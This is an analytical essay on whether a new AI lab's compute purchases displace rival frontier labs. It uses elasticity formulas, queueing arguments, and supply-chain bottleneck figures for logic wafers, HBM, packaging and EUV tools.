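# Whether a new AI lab's chip purchases take compute from its rivals

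## What would it mean for one lab's chips to come out of another's?

Compute is the computing capacity that an AI developer can use. People measure it in chips, in the electrical power the chips draw, or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Developers need compute for training, which sets a model's internal values by processing huge amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model whenever someone uses it. Most accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, can do either job.

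A few companies, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general models. These frontier labs want more compute than suppliers can deliver, and Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* describes the shortage as a roadblock to their growth. Even so, a new lab's chips need not come out of the existing labs' supply. Suppliers may build more when they have more customers, and frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so any chips the new lab does take from others could easily come from buyers outside this group.

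In March 2026 Nvidia announced that Thinking Machines Lab, the startup that Mira Murati co-founded after leaving OpenAI, would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the power that 750,000 homes need, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). As a measure of compute, a gigawatt refers to the accelerators that a data center drawing that much power can run. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 900,000 per gigawatt. Newer chips do more with the same power.

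Nobody had less compute on the day Thinking Machines' gigawatt was announced, because Nvidia had not yet started shipping Rubin. Only the list of customers waiting for the chips had changed. Any loss comes later, and who bears it depends on how accelerators get from the factory to a lab.

### From the wafer to the lab

Nvidia designs the Rubin accelerator but does not manufacture it. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, prints the processor on silicon wafers using N3, its 3-nanometer family of processes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC then uses its CoWoS process to join the processor and memory into a single accelerator, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers build the accelerators into racks. A cloud company buys the racks, installs them in a building with enough power and cooling, and rents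 them out. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or a neocloud, a newer firm such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips.

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that one gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of an older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Building it costs around $50 billion, and renting it costs a lab $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and the Trainium, but TSMC makes those too, and the current generations also use N3. A TPU and a Rubin therefore compete for the same wafers even though different companies order them.

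The lab at the end of the chain usually rents its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, while Google and Meta own most of theirs. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

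Some of these arrangements involve many companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one deployment of more than a gigawatt of TPUs in which Anthropic owns neither the racks nor the data centers. Investment funds and banks committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only for this deal, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five other project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centers. Fluidstack rents the buildings from them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack.

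One lab can therefore lose compute to another at several points, often without the two bidding against each other. TSMC can give Nvidia wafers that Google wanted for TPUs. Nvidia can ship racks to one cloud company before another. A cloud company can give machines to a new customer when another customer's contract ends. Some cloud companies also compete with the labs they rent to. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). When Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, it may be choosing to leave its own lab, Google DeepMind, with fewer.

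### Three places a gigawatt can come from

If Thinking Machines takes its gigawatt in 2027, rival frontier labs may have less compute than they would have had if it had never placed the order. Other buyers may also have less, or suppliers may have produced more in total. These three amounts add up to one gigawatt, and any mixture is possible.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to distinguish compute taken from rival labs from compute taken from existing buyers in general. Suppose a new lab buys 1 gigawatt of chips in a year, and suppliers deliver 20.4 gigawatts instead of the 20 they would have delivered without it. The added supply covers only 0.4 gigawatts of the purchase, so the other 0.6 must come from existing buyers. If rival labs give up 0.2 and everyone else gives up 0.4, then most of the newcomer's compute came from existing buyers, but only a fifth of it came from rivals.

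Real transactions resemble each kind of loss. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A frontier lab gave up machines already in operation to a competitor, but it did so willingly, for up to $15 billion a year, while planning a large expansion of its second site. For other buyers, Patel describes older H100s coming off rental contracts of six months to three years. These chips, which any kind of customer might have rented before, go to whoever will pay most, and some AI labs have signed for as much as $2.40 an hour on hardware that costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy.

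Extra production is harder to identify because the total is growing anyway. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but that does not show that any particular customer caused the growth. A rival's growth also does not show that it lost nothing. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025 while Anthropic was expanding too, but it might have grown even faster without Anthropic in the market. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the effect has to be inferred from how suppliers and buyers respond to an extra order.

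### Losing chips and waiting for them

A buyer who can't get chips this year may get them next year. Patel describes a case involving Google, which he says he pieced together himself from wafer orders and data center activity. Demand for Google's models jumped late in 2025, and the company went back to TSMC for more TPU capacity. TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026, and the rest would have to wait until 2027. If that is right, most of the extra capacity Google wanted was only delayed.

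A rival loses less compute if its chips are delayed than if they never arrive. Suppose it wanted to lease a gigawatt of chips for five years. If they never arrive, it loses five gigawatt-years of compute. If they arrive a year late and then run for the full five years, it loses one gigawatt-year, and it may get better chips, since each new generation does several times the work of the last.

Delay still harms a company whose compute is growing this fast. A lab that triples its capacity every year has 42% less compute at any given date if its entire fleet arrives six months late. A single late order does much less damage. But if the goal is to train a given model first, the early months of a chip's use matter more than the later years, and a delay can do much of the harm of losing the chips.

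### Why the case for a safety-focused lab depends on the answer

Anthropic is the obvious example of a lab founded with safety in mind. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for building frontier models because some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so the research needs an institution that has such models and puts safety first. Anthropic admits that work done for this reason could also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. A later statement from the company, which the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes with some scorn, calls the strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful labs at the frontier than less careful ones.

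For chips, "ground" means a share of compute. If the careful lab's gigawatt would otherwise have gone to its rivals, total frontier compute stays the same and careful labs hold more of it. If the gigawatt comes from new production, the rivals keep all their compute and face another well-equipped competitor. People who worry about the speed of AI development should find the second case much worse.

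The favorable case requires the pool of chips that frontier labs draw on to be fixed, which is a much stronger condition than a fixed total supply. Suppose TSMC cannot make one extra wafer, and the new lab gets a gigawatt of accelerators by outbidding a company that would have used them to recommend videos. The world has as many chips as before, but frontier AI has a gigawatt more. Epoch AI makes the related point that while so much compute sits outside the top labs, Anthropic and OpenAI can keep growing quickly without any acceleration in chip production, although buying out other users may be difficult and expensive.

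Very little of the published debate is about chips, and the closest published argument to a fixed-pool one is about money. It dates from the months after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, when some people accused the company of breaking a commitment not to push the frontier forward. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call*, bhauth (2024) defended the release on the grounds that it would affect investment. Investors who would give X billion dollars to OpenAI if it were the clear leader would not know which of several comparable labs to back, and would split the money, giving perhaps X/3 to each. The total might even shrink, because investors would expect lower profits from labs competing on price. One commenter objected that this seemed to imply that competition leads to worse products.

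Later fundraising fits the objection better than the argument. In early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors, OpenAI raised $110 billion and Anthropic raised $30 billion at around the same time. OpenAI might have raised more as a monopolist, so this isn't conclusive, but there is little sign that investors held back. However, according to Patel, suppliers declined to sign compute deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted that it had the money. During a period like that, a dollar that went to a competitor could have left OpenAI with fewer chips.

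Critics of Anthropic on the same forum argue the other way. They see the company as one of the main drivers of a race, and one expected each new frontier release to bring more investment into the whole supply chain, including compute. That is close to saying that chip supply grows with demand, but it was a comment and nobody developed the argument. Another commenter, who favored Anthropic, remarked in passing that diverting some of Google's and Meta's funds and compute to Anthropic was probably good on balance. Neither camp seems to have asked how many of the chips would otherwise have gone to a rival, though both arguments depend on that number.

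Even if every chip came out of a rival's supply, the transfer would help only if the new owner behaved differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow the frontier on its own and that its core business plan is AI that improves AI. If he is right, the benefit of moving a gigawatt to Anthropic has to come from the safety work done with it, not from restraint. Rivals may also react. In the model in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a subsidy to a careful developer can lead its competitors to take more risk to catch up. The subsidy usually helps when the competitor already sees almost no danger in the technology, but the model has no general result for less extreme cases.

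### Small purchases and gigawatt purchases

A newly founded lab is a minor customer. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in its seed round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*. That would rent a gigawatt of computing capacity for about two months, or roughly 114,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

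Purchases that small can't visibly change a rival's plans, but they may take a larger share of their compute from other buyers than a big order does. A startup that needs machines next month has to rent ones that already exist, so unless those machines were idle, someone else, probably another small tenant, doesn't get them. An order for a gigawatt, placed a year or more ahead, gives suppliers at least some chance to make more. If they can't, the order is big enough that a frontier lab may notice. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) describes a gigawatt as a threshold that only the largest labs had approached.

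A new lab's early chip purchases are therefore almost negligible for anyone deciding whether to start or support one. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. According to Forlini, by October 2026 it had committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. If founding Anthropic took a significant amount of compute from anyone, it did so through orders placed years later, in a market its founders could not have known much about.

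## How can the displaced share be calculated?

The displaced share is the part of a lab's order that other buyers give up.

Suppose that suppliers sell everything they make, at a price where each buyer gets as many chips as it wants. A new lab then wants one more gigawatt of chips at any price. There are no longer enough chips at the old price, so the price rises, which leads suppliers to make more and existing buyers to buy fewer. The price stops rising once the extra output and the chips that existing buyers give up add up to a gigawatt.

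Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which existing buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. (Strictly this is a negative number, and d is its size without the minus sign.)

Let Q be the quantity sold before the lab arrives, Δ the lab's order, and p the proportional rise in the price, so that p is 0.05 for a 5% rise. Suppliers then add s × p × Q, and existing buyers give up d × p × Q. Together these have to cover the order:

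(s + d) × p × Q = Δ

The price therefore rises by p = Δ / (Q × (s + d)). Putting that back into the two expressions gives the standard result:

- supply grows by Δ × s / (s + d)
- other buyers lose Δ × d / (s + d)

The displaced share is d / (s + d), where s is the elasticity of supply and d is the elasticity of demand, taken as a positive number. The size of the market, Q, cancels out because the same order raises the price less in a bigger market, but the smaller rise affects more chips. The formula holds if both elasticities are constant over the price change, which is a reasonable assumption when the order is small compared with the market.

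If s is zero, because every factory is full and no new one can open in time, other buyers lose the whole gigawatt. This is true even if they care very little about price, because the price then rises further until they buy less. If s is very large, suppliers fill the order after a tiny price rise and other buyers lose almost nothing. Economists call these cases perfectly inelastic and perfectly elastic supply. According to Macmillan's summary of Krugman and Wells's textbook, the supply elasticity of a real product depends on how easily producers can get the inputs to expand and how much time they have.

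Studies of computing have used both extremes. *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud* (Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues, 2017) treats the supply of data centers as fixed in the short run and examines how prices could fit demand to it. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) assumes that suppliers can provide any amount of computing at a constant cost, and examines whether cryptocurrency mining would use less electricity if the miners did useful calculations. Both assumptions are defensible over the right period, because the industry can't add data centers immediately but can build many over enough years.

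The same formula is used to estimate how one person's shopping affects farm output. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* applies it to a buyer who leaves the market. When someone stops buying a food, the price falls, other people buy a little more, and producers cut output by only s / (s + d) of what the person gave up. In *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, forum user reallyeli pointed out that people can easily answer the wrong question here. A published price elasticity measures how buyers respond to price changes, but the change in total sales when one buyer leaves (or, for chips, joins) also depends on supply.

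### Which buyers give way

Existing buyers respond differently to price, so d is a weighted average of their elasticities. A group with a share w of purchases and an elasticity e contributes w × e to d and loses Δ × w × e / (s + d). A group that will buy at almost any price loses very little, even if it buys a lot.

Here is an example in which every number is an assumption. The new lab orders 1 gigawatt and the supply elasticity is 0.2. Rival frontier labs make 30% of other purchases, with an elasticity of 0.4. Everyone else makes the remaining 70%, with an elasticity of 1.0. Then

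d = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.82

Other buyers lose 0.82 / 1.02, or about 0.80 gigawatts. Rivals lose about 0.12 gigawatts of that, and total supply grows by about 0.20 gigawatts. With a supply elasticity of 2 instead, total supply grows by about 0.71 gigawatts and rivals lose about 0.04. Rivals bear 15% of the loss in both cases, which is half their share of purchases. Their share of the loss stays the same because supply conditions affect only the size of the total loss.

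The table varies the assumptions one at a time. Amounts are in gigawatts, and some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Assumptions | Supply grows by | Rivals lose | Everyone else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| s = 2 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| s = 0.2, rivals' elasticity is 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| s = 0.2, rivals make half of purchases | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

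The fourth row matters because a lab with a fixed chip budget has an elasticity of about 1, so when chips cost 1% more, it buys about 1% fewer. Assuming that rivals are insensitive to price means assuming they can raise more money when they need it. If they can't, they lose twice as much compute.

Rivals that keep their chips pay more for them. If suppliers were selling 20 gigawatts a year before the order, the price in the original example rises by 4.9%. If that increase applied to the whole $50 billion that Patel gives as the cost of building a gigawatt, each gigawatt would cost about $2.5 billion more. The same reasoning applies to taxes. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* (2025) uses it to analyze a tax on rented servers, where whichever side responds less to price, customers or providers, pays more of the tax. Similarly, a chip buyer that responds little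 to price gives up few chips but a lot of money, some of which might otherwise have paid for researchers or later chips.

A 30% share for rivals may be too low. The median estimates for five frontier labs in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 31% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then, or 41% of the total of just over 15 million reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). These are shares of the chips in use, but the formula uses shares of new purchases. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world total roughly tripled, so at least one large lab was taking a bigger share of new chips than of old ones. The last row of the table may therefore be closer to the truth than the second.

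The elasticities are harder to check. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks buyers of AI output by price sensitivity but doesn't measure it. It describes independent developers as very sensitive, consumer chatbots as moderately sensitive, business software as less so, and uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as hardly sensitive at all. If that ranking also holds for chips, "everyone else" includes some buyers who would be as unwilling to give up compute as any frontier lab, and rivals would bear a larger share of the loss than the example implies.

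### Published elasticities

Published supply elasticities for chips are rare, and the most useful one dates from 1999, when the US International Trade Commission (USITC) investigated whether unfairly cheap memory chips from Taiwan had harmed American producers. USITC's *Dynamic Random Access Memory* explains how its staff chose the elasticities for their model of the market. They first suggested a supply elasticity of 0.5 to 1.0 for American producers, then lowered it to between 0.3 and 0.5 after the side that had brought the case pointed out that factories were already running close to full capacity. They put the demand elasticity at 0.3 to 0.7, since memory had few substitutes and made up only 5 to 10% of the cost of a PC.

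Those ranges imply a displaced share of 38% to 70%. The ranges are informed judgments rather than statistical estimates, and they were made for ordinary memory, whose market has changed greatly since.

The same staff gave producers in countries other than Taiwan a much higher supply elasticity, 3 to 5, because those producers could redirect chips to the United States from elsewhere. This would have increased the supply for American PC makers but left buyers in other countries without those chips. Estimates for AI chips can also count redirected supply as new supply. For example, TSMC could make more accelerators by making fewer phone processors, without increasing its total wafer supply.

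There is more evidence on demand, mostly from cloud computing. Hull and Sattath collect three estimates of the price elasticity of demand for rented general-purpose machines: 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of machines in a more recent paper by Jin, Peng and Wang, and about 0.5 in work by Brand and colleagues. They caution that none of these covers compute in general. The 2013 figure comes from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, which also found that demand for servers bought outright or rented in the traditional way was extremely inelastic. A gigawatt order is more like buying servers than like renting a virtual machine by the hour, so the cloud figures may be too high.

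*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates demand for the models themselves, using 27 weeks of data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The average elasticity is 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the rest of the market. Both figures are for a single company's product in one quality tier, so they include customers who switch to another product and still need compute. Michael St Jules raised a related problem in reallyeli's thread: the formula assumes that demand shifts for one product at a time, so it underestimates the change in output when someone cuts back on several animal products at once. A lab's order likewise tightens supply for TPUs and Nvidia GPUs together, since both use N3 wafers, and buyers who can't avoid the tighter supply by switching chips will cut back less.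 The calculation therefore requires the elasticity for accelerators as a whole, which should be lower than the elasticity for any one of them.

Uncertainty about supply affects the displaced share far more than uncertainty about demand. Across cloud estimates of demand elasticity, which range from 0.5 to 1.2, the displaced share runs from 71% to 86% if the supply elasticity is 0.2, and from 20% to 38% if it is 2. There is almost no published evidence on the supply elasticity.

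### Waiting in a queue

The calculation so far assumes that price decides who gets chips. Suppliers may instead hold the price steady and make customers wait. USITC noted that in 1999 American memory producers responded to a shortage by putting regular customers on allocation (limiting the quantity each could get) and selling less on the open market.

When price and output are both fixed, every chip the new lab receives is one that somebody else doesn't receive yet. The displaced share is 1, and the loss falls entirely on whoever stands behind the lab in the queue. Each of them waits longer by the size of the order divided by monthly output. If suppliers deliver 20 gigawatts a year, or 1.67 a month, a 1-gigawatt order sets everyone behind it back by 0.6 months, about 18 days. (The 20 gigawatts is again an assumption. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would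 need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead.)

The eighteen-day delay applies to every delivery until the queue clears. From the time the lab gets its chips until then, the buyers behind it together have one gigawatt less than they would have had. If rivals placed 30% of those orders, they are short by 0.3 gigawatts. They would be short by only 0.12 if price decided who got the chips, because their willingness to pay more would protect them. If the queue takes two years to clear, rivals lose 0.6 gigawatt-years.

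A rival loses nothing if all its orders are ahead of the newcomer's in the queue. The effect of an order therefore depends heavily on where it is placed in the queue, and suppliers such as Nvidia don't have to fill orders in the sequence they receive them.

### Customers who would have gone to a rival

Both calculations treat the new lab's entire order as additional demand. But without the lab, some of its customers would have used a rival's models, and the rival would have bought chips to serve them. Only the rest of the lab's demand is additional.

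If a is the additional fraction, the new lab raises total demand for chips by a × Δ, and the formula applies only to that amount. Rivals also lose the other (1 − a) × Δ because they have fewer customers to serve.

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve users, according to Epoch AI. If the new lab divides its gigawatt the same way, all of its customers would otherwise have used a rival, and the rival would have needed just as much compute to serve them, then a is 0.5. With the original elasticities, total supply grows by 0.10 gigawatts instead of 0.20, and buyers other than rivals lose 0.34 instead of 0.69. Rivals lose 0.06 to scarcity and 0.50 to lost customers, for a total of 0.56.

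That is almost five times their loss in the original example, and nearly all of it would remain if chips were plentiful. With a supply elasticity of 2, rivals would still lose 0.52 gigawatts. Someone who only compared a rival's compute with and without the new lab would see a large effect and might attribute it to the chip shortage.

The two losses also differ in how they affect training. The rival would have used the half gigawatt to answer customers' requests, so losing it doesn't directly shrink the rival's training runs. But the rival also loses the revenue from those customers, some of which would have paid for training.

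The available evidence on where customers come from covers new models rather than new labs. Fradkin (2025) found that some releases mainly attract new users while others take demand from competing models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from Anthropic's previous model and few or none from other developers. But if Anthropic had never existed, the previous model's users would have used something else. Many would probably have used a rival's model, since Lisk finds that when a proprietary model's price rises, users switch to other proprietary models about 15 times as readily as to open-source ones.

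### Where the formula stops working

A supply curve describes sellers who take the market price as given and expand output until making another chip would no longer be profitable. Nvidia, TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are large enough to choose their prices. They can respond to an extra gigawatt of demand by charging more without increasing output, or by keeping prices down and letting the queue grow, so s depends on their strategies as well as their production capacity.

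Long contracts can also shift the loss from rivals to other buyers. If rivals have already fixed the price and quantity of everything they will receive next year, their elasticity for that year is zero. In the original example, they would then lose nothing, everyone else would lose 0.78 gigawatts, and supply would grow by 0.22 gigawatts. A rival is protected only until its contracts run out or it wants more than it has signed for.

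Suppliers also add chip capacity in large increments. According to USITC, each new memory factory added a lot of capacity at once while demand grew steadily, so supply and demand were chronically out of balance. An extra order might change nothing for a year and then lead a supplier to build a factory much larger than the order required. The formula can therefore be badly wrong about a single order even if it is right on average across many.

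It also leaves out investment that suppliers make because of a customer's purchase commitment rather than a higher price. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which models how AI affects jobs, gives the supply of compute as κ × p^η, where p is the price of compute, η is the supply elasticity and κ is the scale of the infrastructure. A higher price moves suppliers along that curve. A purchase commitment that makes a new factory worth building raises κ, so supply can grow even when the price stays the same.

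The last difficulty is that an accelerator needs several inputs in fixed proportions, so extra memory is no use without a processor to attach it to. In a competitive market, 1/s is the sum, over all the inputs, of c divided by the input's own supply elasticity, where c is the input's share of the accelerator's cost. If the supply of any one input can't expand at all, s is zero, however cheap that input is. If the scarce input has an elasticity of 0.2 and everything else is available without limit, s depends on how much of the cost the scarce input makes up. When it is the whole cost, s is 0.2. When it is a tenth of the cost, s is 2, because even a large rise in its price adds little to the price of the accelerator. The two supply elasticities in the worked example could therefore describe equally tight bottlenecks, one in an expensive part and the other in a cheap one.

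## Which inputs limit AI compute, and how fast can each expand?

An accelerator needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and power to run on, so the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators can be made and run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that next year there are enough processor wafers for 20 gigawatts of accelerators, enough memory for 22 and enough packaging for 30. The industry can make only 20 gigawatts, even if TSMC doubles its packaging capacity. If TSMC instead makes a fifth more wafers, enough for 24 gigawatts, the total rises only to 22, because memory is now the limit.

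This is why the bottleneck keeps moving. Suppliers expand whichever input is scarcest until another becomes scarcer, and they have little reason to go further. For example, TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects to have, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Patel describes a shortage that began in packaging, moved to power and data centers, and by 2026 had moved back to chips.

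An extra order can therefore lead to a lot of construction without adding any compute, if what gets built wasn't scarce. The effect on rivals also depends on who else uses the scarce input. Phone makers buy N3 wafers too, so AI companies can get more by outbidding them. Almost nobody outside AI buys high-bandwidth memory, so when it runs short, supplying one accelerator usually leaves less for another.

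### What four chip designers used in 2025

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which covers the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, these four companies used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the four companies' share fell to roughly 80–85%. Their share of the world's HBM rose sharply in early 2025 and reached nearly 100% in the second half of the year. Yet they used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, which are made into the most advanced processors.

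Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases these shares on the number of chips each company sold in a quarter, which the researchers mostly infer from revenue. They move those sales back in time, by about ten weeks for the processor and eight for memory and packaging, because a chip's inputs are used well before it is sold. They add chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. Then they multiply the number of each type of chip by the inputs it needs, allowing for chips that fail during manufacturing.

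That gives the amount used, which they divide by an estimate of world supply. For logic, they take TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes, divide it by an assumed price per wafer (about $20,000 for 3-nanometer), and scale up the result to include the roughly 10% that other manufacturers make. For packaging, they draw a straight line between analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. They measure HBM in dollars and base the total on Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market in 2025.

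All of these figures involve guesswork. Epoch AI's count of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 is 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. A separate Epoch estimate for all of 2025 gives the four designers over 90% of both packaging and HBM, and 12% of logic. The two packaging figures could both be right, since the full year includes the early months when the four were taking nearly all of the packaging, but neither is precise enough to distinguish 85% from 90%.

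The gap between logic and the other two inputs, HBM and packaging, is much larger than any of these errors. In 2025, an AI chip designer could get more logic wafers by outbidding customers outside AI, but to get more HBM or packaging it mostly had to wait for new capacity or take supply from another AI chip.

Part of the increase in the HBM share came from redirected supply. Chinese companies bought a lot of HBM in 2024, including an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December, just before new US export controls cut off those sales. The American designers could then buy memory that would have gone to China, without anyone making more of it.

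### Packaging

CoWoS connects the processor to its memory through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

Packaging is now the easiest of the chip inputs to expand. Chiam and colleagues described it in March 2026 as tight but easing. The benchmarks Epoch AI uses put TSMC's packaging capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. Capacity had already grown almost fivefold in the two years before that. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and other companies can do it too. Nvidia has used Amkor, a packaging contractor, for some of its H200 chips, and Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's competing method, EMIB, for some TPUs and Trainiums.

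### Memory

An accelerator spends much of its time fetching data, so its speed depends heavily on how fast its memory can deliver that data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast because thousands of wires connect each stack of memory chips to the processor.

All three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines inside them. Demand for HBM is growing faster than the number of accelerators because newer accelerators need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

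Memory manufacturers can't expand production quickly because they have nowhere to put more equipment. They lost money in 2023 because memory prices were so low, and according to Patel they built no new factories for three or four years. A factory takes about two years to build, so he expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are increasing output from the factories they have.

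Memory makers can also make HBM instead of ordinary memory, but HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit, and nearly four times as many for the generation that Rubin uses. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, measured in bits. The same wafers would yield only 20 to 27% of that demand as HBM. With the 10 to 15% fall they expect, the wafers would yield about 8 to 16%. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it earns its makers at least as much as HBM, so AI companies would have to pay extra to get them to switch.

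Replacing HBM with ordinary memory would provide about four times as many bits per wafer, but the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. An HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same edge of the chip would deliver 0.06 to 0.13. The slower speed might be acceptable for AI agents that work unattended for hours, but Patel doubts that customers want them to take days. He points out that labs could already sell slower, cheaper service and mostly don't.

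### Logic wafers

The main accelerator families all moved to TSMC's N3 process at around the same time, so logic went from a mild constraint in 2025 to a severe one in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. They expected AI to use just under 60% of the output, and phones and other processors to use most of the rest.

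By Epoch AI's estimate, TSMC shipped about 400,000 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 1.6 million at an annual rate. At 55,000 per gigawatt of Rubin, that rate would support 29 gigawatts a year if TSMC made nothing else, and about 17 gigawatts at a 60% share. (The industry can install more than this in 2026, because Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, uses an older process and still outsells Rubin.)

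Like the memory makers, TSMC needs more clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before it can install more machines. Patel says a factory takes two to three years to build, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to take at least two years to catch up with demand. Until then, TSMC can move some production steps to other factories, but a customer can get many more wafers only if another customer gets fewer.

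At Epoch's assumed price, the N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin cost about $1.1 billion, roughly 2% of the $50 billion total. If TSMC doubled its price and Nvidia passed on exactly the increase, a gigawatt would cost about 2% more, which would deter almost no buyers. TSMC would have to raise prices enormously to bring demand into line with supply, and Patel says it isn't raising them. It has to choose among its customers instead, so a queue describes this part of the market better than a supply curve does.

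Intel and Samsung also make advanced processors, and the shortage gives customers a reason to try them. Chips could also be made on older TSMC processes, such as the 7-nanometer one Nvidia used for its A100 in 2020. Patel argues that reviving those old factories would help less than a comparison of arithmetic speed suggests. A modern chip may be only about three times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, but the real gap is much larger because models run across many chips at once and lose time whenever data crosses from one to another. At one typical speed of service, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform its older Hopper chips by about 20 times.

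That example partly undercuts Patel's argument, because he also says that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of process. The improvement must have come from design and networking, and Nvidia could presumably apply some of it to chips made on an older process. Patel accepts this, and that companies may do so if compute becomes valuable enough.

### The machines that print the chips

Both advanced processors and advanced memory depend on EUV tools, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, for $300 million to $400 million each. Patel calculates how many of them a gigawatt of Rubin requires. He counts in passes, where one pass means exposing a whole wafer once:

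- 55,000 N3 wafers × about 20 passes each = 1.1 million passes
- the 6,000 5-nanometer wafers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million
- one tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to about 590,000 passes a year
- 2 million / 590,000 = 3.4 tools, which he rounds up to 3.5

An ASML tool lasts for a decade or more, so 3.5 tools can produce a gigawatt of accelerators every year. The 70 or so tools that ASML makes each year could therefore add about 20 gigawatts to annual output, on top of what existing tools can produce. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 tools in early 2026. Patel expects ASML's output to rise to about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the number in use to about 700. If all of them worked on AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts a year.

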